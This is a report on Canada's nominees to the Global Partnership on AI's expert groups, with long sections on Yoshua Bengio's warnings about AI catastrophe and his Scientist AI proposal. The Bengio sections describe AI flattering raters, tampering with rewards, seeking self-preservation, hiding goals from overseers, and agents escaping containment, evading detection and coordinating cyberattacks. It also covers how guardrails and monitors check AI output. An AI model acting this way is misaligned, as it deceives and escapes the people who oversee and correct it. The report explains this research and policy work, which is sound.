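# Canada's nominees to the expert groups of the Global Partnership on AI

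## How Canada nominated experts, and whom it chose

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an intergovernmental initiative on the responsible development and use of AI. It began with a joint statement by Canada and France in 2018, and fourteen countries and the European Union launched it in June 2020. In 2024 it merged its work with that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Member governments nominate outside experts to GPAI's working groups. Canada's nominees included Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award and has since warned of catastrophic risk from AI. Most of the others came from law, health research and business.

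Accounts of GPAI's start differ slightly. Joanna Shields of the British company BenevolentAI, who chaired GPAI's experts in its early years, credited Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and President Emmanuel Macron with launching it in 2018. In her foreword to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*, she added that the two countries established it during their G7 presidencies of 2018 and 2019. The working groups formed only in the summer of 2020.

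GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) describes the partnership's structure at the time. A Council of ministers or deputy ministers made the final decisions, including on who could join. A Steering Committee of five government and six non-government representatives turned the Council's direction into work plans. The 100 to 150 experts made up the Multistakeholder Experts Group (MEG) and sat in four working groups: Responsible AI, Data Governance, Future of Work, and Innovation and Commercialization. Responsible AI also had a subgroup on the pandemic. Canada was the Council's first chair, and its term ended at the Paris summit in November 2021, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne attends the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Paris Summit* (2021).

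Staff at a centre of expertise in Montreal, now called CEIMIA, supported the Responsible AI and Data Governance groups. Staff at a second centre, in Paris at the French computing research institute Inria, supported the other two groups. Experts suggested projects but did not have full control over which ones were chosen. The Responsible AI group set up five internal committees after the 2020 summit, on subjects from drug discovery to education. After talks with the Steering Committee and Council, it gave priority to two projects for 2021, one on climate and one on social media, and shared a third, on drug discovery, with the pandemic subgroup (GPAI, *Responsible AI Working Group Report*, 2021).

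### From nomination to a seat

Member governments nominated experts to the MEG, and GPAI assigned each expert to a working group at the start of the calendar year. In practice each member sent one or two people to a group. GPAI's *Innovation and Commercialization Working Group Report* (2021) and *Future of Work Working Group Report November 2021* (2025) both give this figure, for groups of 35 and 34 experts respectively.

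Once they joined a group, Canada's nominees served as individuals and did not represent the Canadian government or their employers. The work was voluntary and took about six to eight hours a month. Experts had to pay for their own travel unless their government or organisation covered it. Groups met roughly monthly, and the Responsible AI group held ten meetings between January and mid-November 2022. GPAI printed a notice on the groups' reports that the contents reflected the experts' opinions and not necessarily those of GPAI's members.

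In 2021, GPAI also began accepting experts who nominated themselves. Candidates sent a CV, a background form and a statement of interest, and could add one reference letter. The centres ran the competition, the Steering Committee selected the experts and the Council approved the selections. GPAI took fifteen people this way in 2021 and planned another call for May 2022. The Responsible AI and Data Governance groups welcomed new self-nominated experts at their first meetings of 2022.

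A group's co-chairs could invite observers to fill a gap in expertise or to help with a particular project, without involving any government.

GPAI's pages give different terms for its experts. The 2021 FAQ gives three years, while an undated page about expert participation gives "a renewable term of 1-2 years". The undated page describes the December 2020 plenary as the first and does not mention self-nomination, so it is probably the older of the two, and GPAI may have changed the rule. The lists of experts fit the longer term better, since all nine Canadians of 2020 were still there in late 2022 and seven of them had gone a year later. Experts did not always leave when their terms ended. GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2022) thanked six project leaders whose terms were about to expire, and two of them, Shameek Kundu and Teki Akuetteh Falconer, were back on the list in 2023.

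### The Canadians on the lists

The co-chairs of each group introduced their members in a series of blog posts in 2020, from which the table takes its names and affiliations. The posts' titles all begin *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's* and end *work on Responsible AI* (Bengio and Chatila), *work on data governance* (Tennison), *work on the future of work* (Harayama and Bauer), *work on Innovation and Commercialization* (Soulié-Fogelman and Gagné) and, for the subgroup, *Pandemic Response*. The table's last column comes from the annex to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023).

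| Group in 2020 | Expert | Affiliation in 2020 | On the 2023 list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | Yoshua Bengio (co-chair) | Mila, the Quebec AI institute | No |
| Responsible AI | Catherine Régis | University of Montréal | Yes, as co-chair |
| Data Governance | Kim McGrail | University of British Columbia | Yes |
| Data Governance | Carole Piovesan | INQ Data Law | No |
| Future of Work | John Hepburn | Mitacs and CIFAR, two Canadian research organisations | No |
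| Future of Work | Sean Hinton | SkyHive | No |
| Innovation and Commercialization | Jean-François Gagné (co-chair) | Element AI | No |
| Innovation and Commercialization | Foteini Agrafioti | Royal Bank of Canada and its AI lab, Borealis AI | No |
| Pandemic subgroup | Marzyeh Ghassemi | University of Toronto | No |

Sean Hinton is not Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto neural-network pioneer, who appears on none of these lists.

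Only the Data Governance and pandemic posts list a country beside each name. The other six people are labelled "Canada" in later lists, but this does not prove that the Canadian government nominated them, because GPAI used the labels in two ways. Some labels indicate who nominated the expert. Marta Kwiatkowska of Oxford University is labelled "EU", and Paul Suetens of the Belgian university KU Leuven is listed as "Belgium / European Union nominee" in GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2022). Other labels depend on the expert's job. GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2021) lists Paola Villarreal under Mexico, when she worked for that country's science council, and she was listed under the USA a year later, when she worked for Snap. Francesca Rossi's label changed from Italy to the United States between the 2021 and 2022 lists, although she stayed at IBM Research. A Canadian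 at a Canadian university would be labelled "Canada" under either practice.

The dates are better evidence that Canada nominated the nine people in the table. Nobody could nominate themselves in 2020, and GPAI's participation page stated that members had nominated the experts in the working groups. All nine were full experts that year, so a member very likely nominated each of them, and it is hard to see which member other than Canada would have done so. The numbers also fit, with two people in each of the four groups, the most that members usually sent, and one in the subgroup. Bengio and his French co-chair, Raja Chatila, also wrote that Canada and France had invited them to lead their group.

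Four more people with Canadian ties took part as observers. Marc-Antoine Dilhac of ALGORA Lab was in the Responsible AI group from 2020 to 2022, listed without a country. The Innovation and Commercialization group had three in 2020: Robert Asselin of the Business Council of Canada, the patent lawyer Natalie Raffoul, and Neeraj Gupta of the company Attabotics. Raffoul and Gupta were not Canada's nominees. GPAI recorded that the group's co-chairs, including Gagné, had nominated eight observers, two of them Canadian, mostly to supply expertise in intellectual property. Raffoul and Gupta are the only observers labelled "Canada" on GPAI's list. Asselin was no longer on the list by then, and there is no record of who nominated him.

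The Canadian experts stayed the same between 2020 and 2022, but their roles changed. Bengio was still co-chair in November 2021, but by November 2022 Régis had replaced him and he was an ordinary member. Gagné also gave up his chair that year, to Laurence Liew of AI Singapore, and stayed on as an expert. The pandemic subgroup merged into Responsible AI in February 2022, which brought Ghassemi into the main group, and McGrail now sat in two groups. The 2022 Responsible AI list therefore marks four people as Canadian, although the text of the same report gives the number of members based in Canada as two. GPAI did not explain the difference, which is another reason not to rely on the labels.

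The main change came in 2023, when the annex marked only three people as Canadian: Régis, McGrail and a newcomer, Alexandre Shee of the data company Sama, who was in the Future of Work group. Innovation and Commercialization had no Canadian. How Shee joined is less certain than how the nine before him did, because by 2023 experts could apply directly.

That makes ten named experts in all. CEIMIA's *Activity Report*, which runs to the end of March 2024, gives a higher figure of 14 Canadian experts "appointed or elected to GPAI since its inception", seven of them from Quebec, but does not name them. The 2021 and 2022 working group lists add no names, since everyone they mark as a Canadian expert is already in the table, and the public record does not show who the other four are. CEIMIA may have reached 14 by adding the four observers to the ten experts, but "appointed or elected" is an odd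 description of people whom co-chairs invited to help. Some of the other four may instead have been Canadians working abroad, whom GPAI listed under another country.

### CEIMIA and the merger with the OECD

CEIMIA appears in English documents from 2020 as ICEMAI, the International Centre of Expertise in Montréal for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It is a non-profit with 19 member organisations from government, business, universities and civil society. In 2024 Marc-Etienne Ouimette, who led AI policy at Amazon's cloud business, chaired its board, and John Hepburn, one of the 2020 nominees, was its secretary. CEIMIA helped run the competition for self-nominated experts, but it has no power to nominate for Canada. Most of its work was project management, which meant finding research partners through public tenders, coordinating the groups and helping host countries stage the annual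 summits.

GPAI noted in 2023 that Canada and France supplied its base annual budget. Projects that needed more money had to find sponsors. By March 2024 CEIMIA had put more than C$3.5 million of seed money into its own and GPAI's projects, and had attracted more than C$7.7 million from other sources. Britain was by far the largest outside backer, giving $3.3 million for work on data justice and data trusts (bodies that look after data on behalf of the people it concerns) and $2.1 million for a database on carbon neutrality. Singapore gave $1.5 million to test privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations use sensitive data without exposing it. For Data Governance experts such as McGrail and Piovesan, this meant that how far their group's ideas went beyond a first report depended largely on money from other governments.

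CEIMIA also had an explicit brief to promote Canadian expertise. It reported that experts or organisations from Quebec and the rest of Canada took an active part in 56% of the projects it supported. So Canada stayed involved in GPAI's work after the number of Canadian experts fell in 2023, because much of its contribution had always come through the Montreal centre's staff and budget.

GPAI had grown to 29 members by March 2024, and a third centre, to support work on generative AI, was due to open in Tokyo at NICT, Japan's communications research institute. In mid-2024, GPAI and the OECD combined their AI work in what they call an integrated partnership. The old groups' reports now carry a disclaimer that experts planned them before the merger and that they do not reflect members' positions. The disclaimer appears, for example, on the OECD's page *Working Group on Innovation and Commercialisation*.

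The new arrangement keeps a ministerial Council, which now also includes representatives of business, civil society, trade unions, the technical community and the three centres. Below it, a Plenary meets twice a year and is the main working body, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. The OECD also had its own network of AI experts. The OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (July 2024) describes them as volunteers with an advisory role who take part as members or observers, much as GPAI's experts had done.

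*About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* lists 44 countries and more than 240 experts in the partnership as of 2026. The centres in Canada, France and Japan rely on national funding and support nine "GPAI Associated Projects" under the 2026 work plan. One project pairs teams building AI systems with expert mentors, and another helps public bodies share their data. Two are new in 2026: one on AI for many languages and cultures, and an open platform for collecting good practice in the use of AI. The centres invite anyone who wants to contribute to contact them, so a Canadian researcher can now offer to work on a GPAI project without waiting for a government nomination.

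It is unclear whether Canada still nominates experts. It hosts a centre that is represented on the Council, but neither GPAI nor the OECD appears to have published a list of Canada's current nominees. The last dated list, from November 2023, includes Régis, McGrail and Shee, and is at least partly out of date. A later version of GPAI's *Responsible AI* page lists Amir Banifatemi and Francesca Rossi as co-chairs in place of Régis and Chatila. The latest posted list for Innovation and Commercialisation includes one Canadian, Marc-André Sirard of Université Laval, as a "specialist", a category separate from the group's experts.

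## Yoshua Bengio: from co-chairing a working group to warning of catastrophe

Bengio is the best known of Canada's nominees, and he has warned repeatedly that AI could cause a catastrophe. Those warnings do not appear in his early work for GPAI. When he and Raja Chatila of Sorbonne University became co-chairs of the Responsible AI group in July 2020, its main concerns were bias, misinformation and unequal access to technology. By his own account, he changed his mind after ChatGPT was released in late 2022, and by then he had stepped down as co-chair.

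### The Responsible AI group and the drug discovery roadmap

The group's first project was a catalogue of existing work on responsible AI, so that members could find gaps and avoid duplication. A steering committee that included Chatila and Régis, but not Bengio, received nine bids and chose The Future Society, a policy non-profit. The Future Society described 30 promising initiatives and made nine recommendations, according to GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020). UNESCO had recommended some of the group's 30 experts. Slightly more than half of the 30 came from outside technical fields.

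In their post introducing the group, Bengio and Chatila said they wanted ways to reduce bias, discrimination and inequity, and tools to assess AI systems for safety, robustness, accountability, transparency, fairness and respect for human rights. The November report added concerns about fake news, manipulation through advertising and social media, and the environmental impact of machine learning. It also warned that AI could exclude people who were already disadvantaged. Both documents mention safety only in lists of desirable qualities, and neither mentions loss of control. Yet Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, an observer in the group, had written about that danger, and Bengio later cited his work.

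Bengio's other main project was a roadmap for using AI to discover drugs for public benefit. He led it with Alice Oh of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, who co-chaired the pandemic subgroup. GPAI's *AI and Pandemic Response Working Group* (2021) summarises the roadmap. AI could help researchers find new kinds of drugs and run faster, cheaper clinical trials. But companies invest too little in some drugs the public needs, such as new antibiotics and treatments for neglected diseases, because they expect to earn too little from them. Better AI does not solve this market failure, because even if it makes a drug cheaper to discover, someone still has to pay for trials and production.

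Data were a second problem. AI systems need a lot of data, but drug companies keep much of theirs as trade secrets because patents do not cover such data and copyright gives too little protection.

The roadmap made seven recommendations, most of them to governments. It called for public funding of academic research with open results, and for grants to build open datasets. It also proposed a new form of procurement, in which governments would pay part of a company's research costs and then reward it for results. In return, companies would share more data, and licences would keep prices low in poorer countries. Governments would offer separate incentives for clinical trials that companies would not otherwise fund, and an international non-profit would coordinate the work. The roadmap recommended further research on how to persuade companies to share trial data, which also raise privacy concerns.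 For 2022, the project's leaders planned an updated paper and talks with governments and drug companies.

Bengio had stepped down as co-chair by November 2022, but an undated OECD profile, *Yoshua Bengio*, still links him to GPAI and lists him in the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures.

### How his view changed

Bengio described his change of mind in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), an open letter to AI researchers on the news site Transformer. For years, he wrote, he had played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time. ChatGPT convinced him that AI was much more advanced than he had assumed, while researchers still did not know how to control it. He then decided to devote himself to reducing the risks. He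 wrote this almost four years later to persuade others to make a similar change, but his account is consistent with the GPAI documents of 2020.

In February 2025, Bengio and twelve co-authors published a full version of his argument. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) described the likelihood of a catastrophe as unknown but the worst case as human extinction. By September 2026 he was telling the UN Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", though he added that the future remained uncertain and debated.

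### Why he thinks people could lose control

Bengio's argument in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) begins with how companies train AI. A model first learns to imitate human writing. Developers then use reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. They reward correct answers, completed tasks and replies that human raters like. After training, the model behaves as if it were still pursuing those rewards. Bengio uses "seeks" and "tries" as shorthand for this behaviour, and does not claim that the AI is conscious.

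The next difficulty is giving an AI the right goals. Developers cannot list every unacceptable action in advance, so an AI may follow an instruction literally and defeat its purpose. For example, raters often prefer answers that agree with them, so training a model for approval can teach it to flatter people. An AI may also learn a goal that matches what developers want during training but leads to different behaviour later.

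Many goals also lead to the same intermediate steps. An AI that is switched off cannot finish its task, so staying in operation helps with almost any goal, as does gaining resources and control. Training an AI to imitate human writing may strengthen its tendency to preserve itself, because that writing is full of people trying to survive. Bengio and colleagues also discuss "reward tampering", in which an AI takes over the mechanism that gives it rewards. It would then have a reason to stop people from taking the mechanism back.

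An AI that was weaker than its human overseers would do better to hide such goals than to resist openly. It could behave well while people were able to correct it, then pursue those goals once they no longer could. If this is right, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety. A more capable AI could copy itself, break into computer systems and persuade or pay people to act for it, so it would not need robots at first.

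Bengio thinks competition makes all this worse. Companies expect the most capable and autonomous systems to earn the most, and a company that stops to check for dangers may fall behind. Governments fear that a rival will gain a military advantage. Each company or government may accept a risk that would be unacceptable to all of them together. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union both risked nuclear war for a strategic advantage. They see global coordination as the only solution.

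Bengio set out what such coordination should involve in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September 2026. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and to deploy. They would also need liability insurance and a licence, as in aviation or nuclear energy, and would have to report all security incidents. His list of global threats also included misuse by terrorists and the concentration of power.

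Much of his recent evidence comes from incidents in 2026. OpenAI disclosed that a large group of AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, in July. Bengio wrote that agents in recent incidents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated cyberattacks. These incidents support the parts of his argument about badly chosen goals and deception. They are weaker evidence that AI will try to survive or seize power, and Bengio wrote only that self-preservation "may" explain some AI behaviour.

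### Objections to the argument

Some people expect advanced AI to be benevolent, as most humans are. Bengio and colleagues would welcome this but do not see how current training could ensure it. Others hope that people and AI could reach mutually beneficial agreements, as countries do. The authors argue that such agreements last when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict, and that an AI that no longer needed people would have less reason to honor them. Humans have driven many species to extinction without meaning to, and the authors think a much more powerful AI could do the same to us.

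A harder objection is that nobody knows how likely any of this is. Bengio and colleagues reply that when a possible harm is extreme and its probability unknown, people should assess the risk before running the experiment. They also cite surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence above 10%. Those surveys show that the worry is common among experts, but they do not measure the risk itself. The case for caution is still strong because it only requires that the probability be too high to ignore.

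At the UN, Bengio acknowledged the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the dangers as marketing. He answered that many independent experts had confirmed the behaviour he described. Their confirmation shows that the incidents were real, but not that more capable systems would cause a catastrophe.

Companies also argue that if they slow down, a less careful rival or China will build such AI first. Bengio rejects this because he thinks no company is ready to build it safely, and neither is the United States or China. At the UN, he called the race a product of the companies' own choices. His argument is a good reason for everyone to stop, but it leaves open what a single company should do if the others carry on. He does not expect governments to regulate enough in time.

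### Scientist AI and LawZero

Bengio's technical proposal is to build AI that understands the world without pursuing goals in it. He calls this Scientist AI, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop it. The 2025 paper proposed using it to help scientists with research, check the actions of AI agents, and help researchers build more powerful AI safely.

LawZero announced a mathematical framework for the idea on 2 July 2026, in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. The paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), concerns one component, the Predictor. Given a question *y* and a context *x*, the Predictor gives a probability *Q*(*y* | *x*). This should come close to the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a set of starting assumptions and all the data.

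If a newspaper has printed claim X, the training data must record that the newspaper made the claim, which is true even if X is false. X itself is treated as an unknown whose probability the Predictor must estimate. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts from the start. An ordinary language model learns to write what a person would write next, whereas the Predictor has to explain why the person wrote it. For hard questions, a second component, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is.

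During training, developers must also never reward the Predictor, or choose between versions of it, based on what happens after they release its answers. The Predictor can forecast the effects of an answer, but training gives it no reason to prefer one effect to another.

A guardrail then checks each answer before release. The designers define a harmful event *H*, and the Predictor estimates the probability of *H* if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. The guardrail converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold. For example, an increase in the risk of harm from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7 to the log-odds.

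The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training will produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would add too much risk even with the guardrail:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

The paper groups possible Predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and training can multiply that share by at most *C*. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000.

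Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because a serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which random errors rarely do. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training rewards harm. The proof takes only a few lines once one accepts that *C* has a limit, so the main question is how small the two numbers are. The paper gives reasons but no measurements. *R* would be hard to measure because the Predictors that matter are those that predict well, and an untrained network almost never does.

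The paper states what the data preparation must achieve but does not provide a finished algorithm. It also does not cover honest mistakes, misuse or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. The work is still at an early stage, but LawZero (2026) announced on 16 September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million for it.

### Objections to Scientist AI

A system trained to predict might learn to change the world so that its predictions come true. Bengio and colleagues respond to this concern that the Predictor trains on a fixed set of data, so influencing the world would not improve its score. It also keeps no memory between questions, which makes long-term planning harder.

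Goals could still arise inside the network by accident. The paper argues that a hidden goal could do serious harm only through a pattern of coordinated errors, which is the case the theorem covers. This argument is only as reliable as the paper's estimates of *C* and *R*.

An AI may also contain information that its answers do not reveal. The Explainer partly solves this problem by putting reasons into ordinary language and being trained with a penalty for reasons that do not fit together. The paper acknowledges that anything the system cannot express in words could stay hidden.

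*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) criticises the use of Scientist AI as a guardrail. It presents theorems to show that a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI. It also asks why anyone would use an untrusted agent if a Scientist AI of similar ability were available. The 2025 paper proposing Scientist AI partly answers this question by noting that society may build agents anyway and would then need a way to check them. The objection about filters is still open, since the 2026 paper leaves hostile prompts for later work.

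Someone could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and telling it the results. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this risk and call for security measures and laws to prevent it. So even a successful Scientist AI would depend partly on regulation, which Bengio doubts will come in time.

### The international report and Canada's advisory group

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which surveys the evidence on advanced AI and its risks. The most recent edition came out in 2026. A panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU advises him on the report's content. The British government's *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members* (2025) lists Mona Nemer, Canada's chief science advisor, as the country's nominee.

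The report is a collective work, and its findings are separate from Bengio's own views. Bengio and colleagues cite the 2025 edition as one source for growing evidence of deception and self-preservation in AI systems. Scientist AI is a proposal by Bengio and his co-authors, not the panel, and the call for researchers to leave AI companies is Bengio's alone.

In Canada, he chairs a group that advises the industry minister and the Canadian AI Safety Institute on AI risks and how to address them. According to the Government of Canada's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group*, the group launched in February 2025 and has ten members, including Joelle Pineau of McGill University. It normally meets every six to eight weeks. The group may contribute to reports, but the department that runs it must approve them before publication. Members must withdraw from discussions in which they have a conflict of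 interest, which for Bengio would presumably include any discussion of LawZero's funding.

### His statements since September 2026

Bengio has spoken out often since the Hugging Face incident. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), he called the recent cybersecurity incidents a preview of losing control of AI. A week later, in an AFP interview published by The Korea Times as *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he compared AI to nuclear weapons as a problem that countries must manage together. He described the destruction of humanity as an extreme outcome and added that even the shutdown of a banking system would be very serious. He also worried that AI agents could form personal connections with people and use those connections to persuade them, with serious consequences for democracy.

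In his October letter, Bengio asked staff at the leading AI companies to leave if they truly put safety first. He accepted that there were real reasons to stay, such as better access to information and resources, but thought that safety teams were not slowing the race enough. He wrote that he had never been more confident of finding a way to keep AI under human control, but that LawZero and similar groups lacked time and people. On 24 November, CBS News quoted him as saying, "We're racing towards huge dangers."

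## Nominees from law, health research and business

Most of Canada's other nominees worked on harms that AI was already causing or might soon cause, such as discrimination, misuse of personal data and worse jobs. Catherine Régis, the law professor who took over from Bengio as co-chair of Responsible AI, has set out her own views on AI risk. For most of the others, the main evidence of their views is their working groups' joint reports, which show what a group worried about but not what each member thought.

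### Catherine Régis and Marc-Antoine Dilhac

Mila's *Portrait of Catherine Régis* dates her term as co-chair from 2021 to 2023, so she probably succeeded Bengio at the very end of 2021.

In 2023, Régis and Raja Chatila led a group with projects on social media, the environment, pandemics, gender inclusion and the spread of responsible AI practices. For 2024, it proposed a joint project with the Data Governance group on public registers of the algorithms that governments use. People can learn from such a register, for example, that software helps decide their welfare claims. In November 2024, GPAI's experts published case studies of registers in Chile, the EU and Britain. None of these projects was mainly about loss of control over AI.

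In December 2024, CIFAR appointed Régis co-director of Canada's new research program on AI safety. Brooks (2024) interviewed her and her co-director, Nicolas Papernot, a Toronto computer scientist who works on privacy and security, at the time of the appointment for *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program*. Régis said that lawyers instinctively anticipate risks and look for ways to reduce them. Much of her work concerns AI systems that may infringe human rights, and she also mentioned harm to democratic institutions. In health care, she expected AI to improve patients' lives but thought the risks could be significant without proper governance.

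Régis proposes monitoring an AI system throughout its life and having a way to put things right when it causes harm. A hospital that tested a diagnostic system only before buying it, for instance, could miss errors that appeared later as its patients or equipment changed. She also wants countries to act together to limit market concentration, protect human rights, narrow the gap between countries with and without AI, and agree on "common red lines".

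She did not say what those red lines should be. They could include the dangerous capabilities that worry Bengio, and she and Papernot agreed that AI raises problems over different time horizons. Her approach could therefore cover catastrophic risk, but she did not name it as a main concern.

Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reported that the program has a budget of C$27 million and that its directors want safety research to proceed alongside the adoption of AI. Régis, a former GPAI co-chair, and Papernot chair the council that sets the program's priorities and decides what to fund. CIFAR's *Catherine Régis* still listed her as co-director in July 2026. In August 2025, CIFAR publicised a call for research on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. That November, it launched safety research networks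 on fake evidence in court and on inequality between languages.

Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher at the University of Montréal, was an observer in the same working group. According to *Public Awareness Working Group*, a page from Canada's industry department (ISED), he initiated the Montreal Declaration for a responsible development of AI in 2017 and led its scientific committee. The department describes him there as an expert in GPAI's group, but GPAI lists him as an observer.

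The final Declaration, from 2018, has ten principles, including privacy, equity, democratic participation and prudence. It also states that only human beings should make a decision to kill. The principle of prudence, that developers should anticipate harmful consequences and take steps to avoid them, is broad enough to cover a catastrophe, but most of the text is about rights, fairness and democracy. Régis helped to draft the Declaration, so two members of the Responsible AI group had worked on a shared set of principles before GPAI existed.

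Dilhac ran an international consultation on the ethics of AI for UNESCO in 2020 and a European one for the Council of Europe in 2021. He studies how algorithms change political institutions and people's relations with one another.

### The SAFE project

GPAI took up the dangers of advanced AI more directly after the release of ChatGPT. The United States asked the experts for a quick analysis of generative AI, and in May 2023 they held a town hall with member governments, online and in person. Governments asked about threats to democracy, safety and education, and about gaps in existing regulation. Days later, the G7 leaders called on GPAI to run practical projects on generative AI. The experts proposed Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE), the first GPAI project to span all the working groups.

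According to NICT's *SAFE Project*, the Tokyo centre invited about 400 OECD and GPAI experts to apply and selected 18. Inma Martinez, who had chaired the MEG, led work on the technical safety of large language models and on the data they use. Cyrus Hodes, an observer in the pandemic subgroup in 2020, led work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The experts first met in October 2024 and the project ended that December.

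Hodes and Corruble (2025), in *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape*, presented a database of about 80 articles on risks and possible solutions. They put the risks under three headings:

- Malicious use includes cyberattacks, bioterrorism, disinformation and mass surveillance.
- Negative externalities are side effects on society, such as bias, job losses and the erosion of human skills.
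- Misalignment covers AI systems that deceive people, copy themselves or escape human control.

Each article on a risk explains the risk's causes and links to articles on ways to reduce it. A risk with no such links marks a gap where governments might fund research or consider new rules. Users can also filter the articles by the type of harm, the type of AI and the stage at which a problem arises.

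This report began with the risk of human extinction, unlike the Responsible AI group's 2020 report. Hodes and Corruble cited a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which 38% to 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. So GPAI's experts eventually treated catastrophic risk as part of their subject, although member governments did not approve the report.

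The database is more useful for finding gaps than for choosing a solution, because it mainly catalogues safety measures and does not systematically test or rank them. A risk linked to several measures may still lack a good solution. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, helped pay for the work. According to the OECD's *AI safety solutions mapping*, the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai has since expanded the mapping into a project called GRASP. The rest of SAFE's work appeared in June 2025 as GPAI's *Assuring AI in 2025*, which reviewed the work of national AI safety institutes and made recommendations on testing models.

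Hodes and Corruble credited no Canadian nominee in the mapping report. NICT's project page gives the number of selected experts but not their names, so one of Canada's nominees may still have worked on another part of SAFE.

### Kim McGrail and Carole Piovesan on data

Kim McGrail of the University of British Columbia has one of the clearest records of work for GPAI among Canada's nominees. She helped steer the Data Governance group's founding framework in 2020 and was the group's link with the pandemic subgroup. She later led a project on privacy-enhancing technologies with Shameek Kundu, then at the company TruEra.

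In GPAI's *Ai & Pandemic Response Sub-Working Group Report* (2020), the pandemic subgroup saw danger in using too little data as well as too much. Its experts argued that the existing emphasis on privacy meant missed opportunities to save lives. But they also described the public's serious lack of confidence in COVI, a Canadian contact-tracing app that used AI and collected more sensitive data than most such apps.

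Federated learning is one privacy-enhancing technology. Each hospital keeps its patients' records on site, trains a copy of a model on them, and sends only the model's changes to a central computer, which combines the changes from all the hospitals.

McGrail and Kundu's team interviewed specialists in 2022 and collected more than 20 possible uses in health, climate and work. They asked whether each was feasible, would benefit society and could teach lessons others could reuse. Most ideas failed because no particular organisation was ready to take charge, even when it was easy to identify a type of organisation, such as a hospital or a municipality, that could run the project.

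The group chose to model how people's movements spread disease in a pandemic. Existing models used anonymous totals, which show how many people travelled but not who might have met whom. Data from phones, shop payments or public transport could show those contacts, but would also reveal much about people's private lives. The group hoped that privacy-enhancing technologies would allow more accurate models without that intrusion. GPAI's experts published a demonstration with Singaporean partners in November 2023.

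The OECD's *Working Group on Data Governance* lists McGrail as a co-lead. She also advised on GPAI's *The Role of Government as a Provider of Data for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a tool for governments deciding whether to share their data with AI developers.

Carole Piovesan, a lawyer at INQ Data Law, joined McGrail on the advisory group for a project on data trusts, whose trustees have a legal duty to the people whose data they manage. In 2022, the project tested the idea on cycling in London, small farms in India and climate migration in Peru. Cycling looked promising, since cyclists could pool their journey data and use it to argue for better routes. The other two were harder, partly because local law did not give people the rights over data that a trust needs. The project's researchers recommended looking at other community-run bodies that did not need trustees.

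This result shows that better technology can protect data, but cannot supply missing legal rights or an organisation willing to take responsibility.

After Canada announced its AI safety institute in November 2024, Piovesan credited the government with drawing on the country's existing strengths, according to BetaKit's *CIFAR leader expects CAISI to help inform AI policy in Canada*. Her comment supports research into AI's risks but does not show which risks she considers most serious.

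### Marzyeh Ghassemi on unequal medical AI

Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist then at the University of Toronto, was one of the pandemic subgroup's 21 members. She was not on the committee that supervised its first study, so her influence on it is unclear. But the study found that AI tools for reading chest scans relied mostly on images from the United States and Europe, with few from patients elsewhere, which was close to her own research.

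Ghassemi's research shows that a model can also fail some patients within a single country. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari, Ghassemi and three colleagues trained models on three large collections of chest X-rays, with 707,626 images in all. The models learned to recognise various diseases or to report "no finding". The researchers then asked how often a model reported "no finding" for a patient who was in fact ill:

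underdiagnosis rate = ill patients labelled "no finding" ÷ all ill patients

They calculated this rate separately for each group of patients. A model can be accurate on average and still miss many more illnesses in one group than in another, and a patient it wrongly labels healthy may wait longer for treatment. In the largest collection, from a Boston hospital, the rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and patients on Medicaid, US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was higher still for some patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

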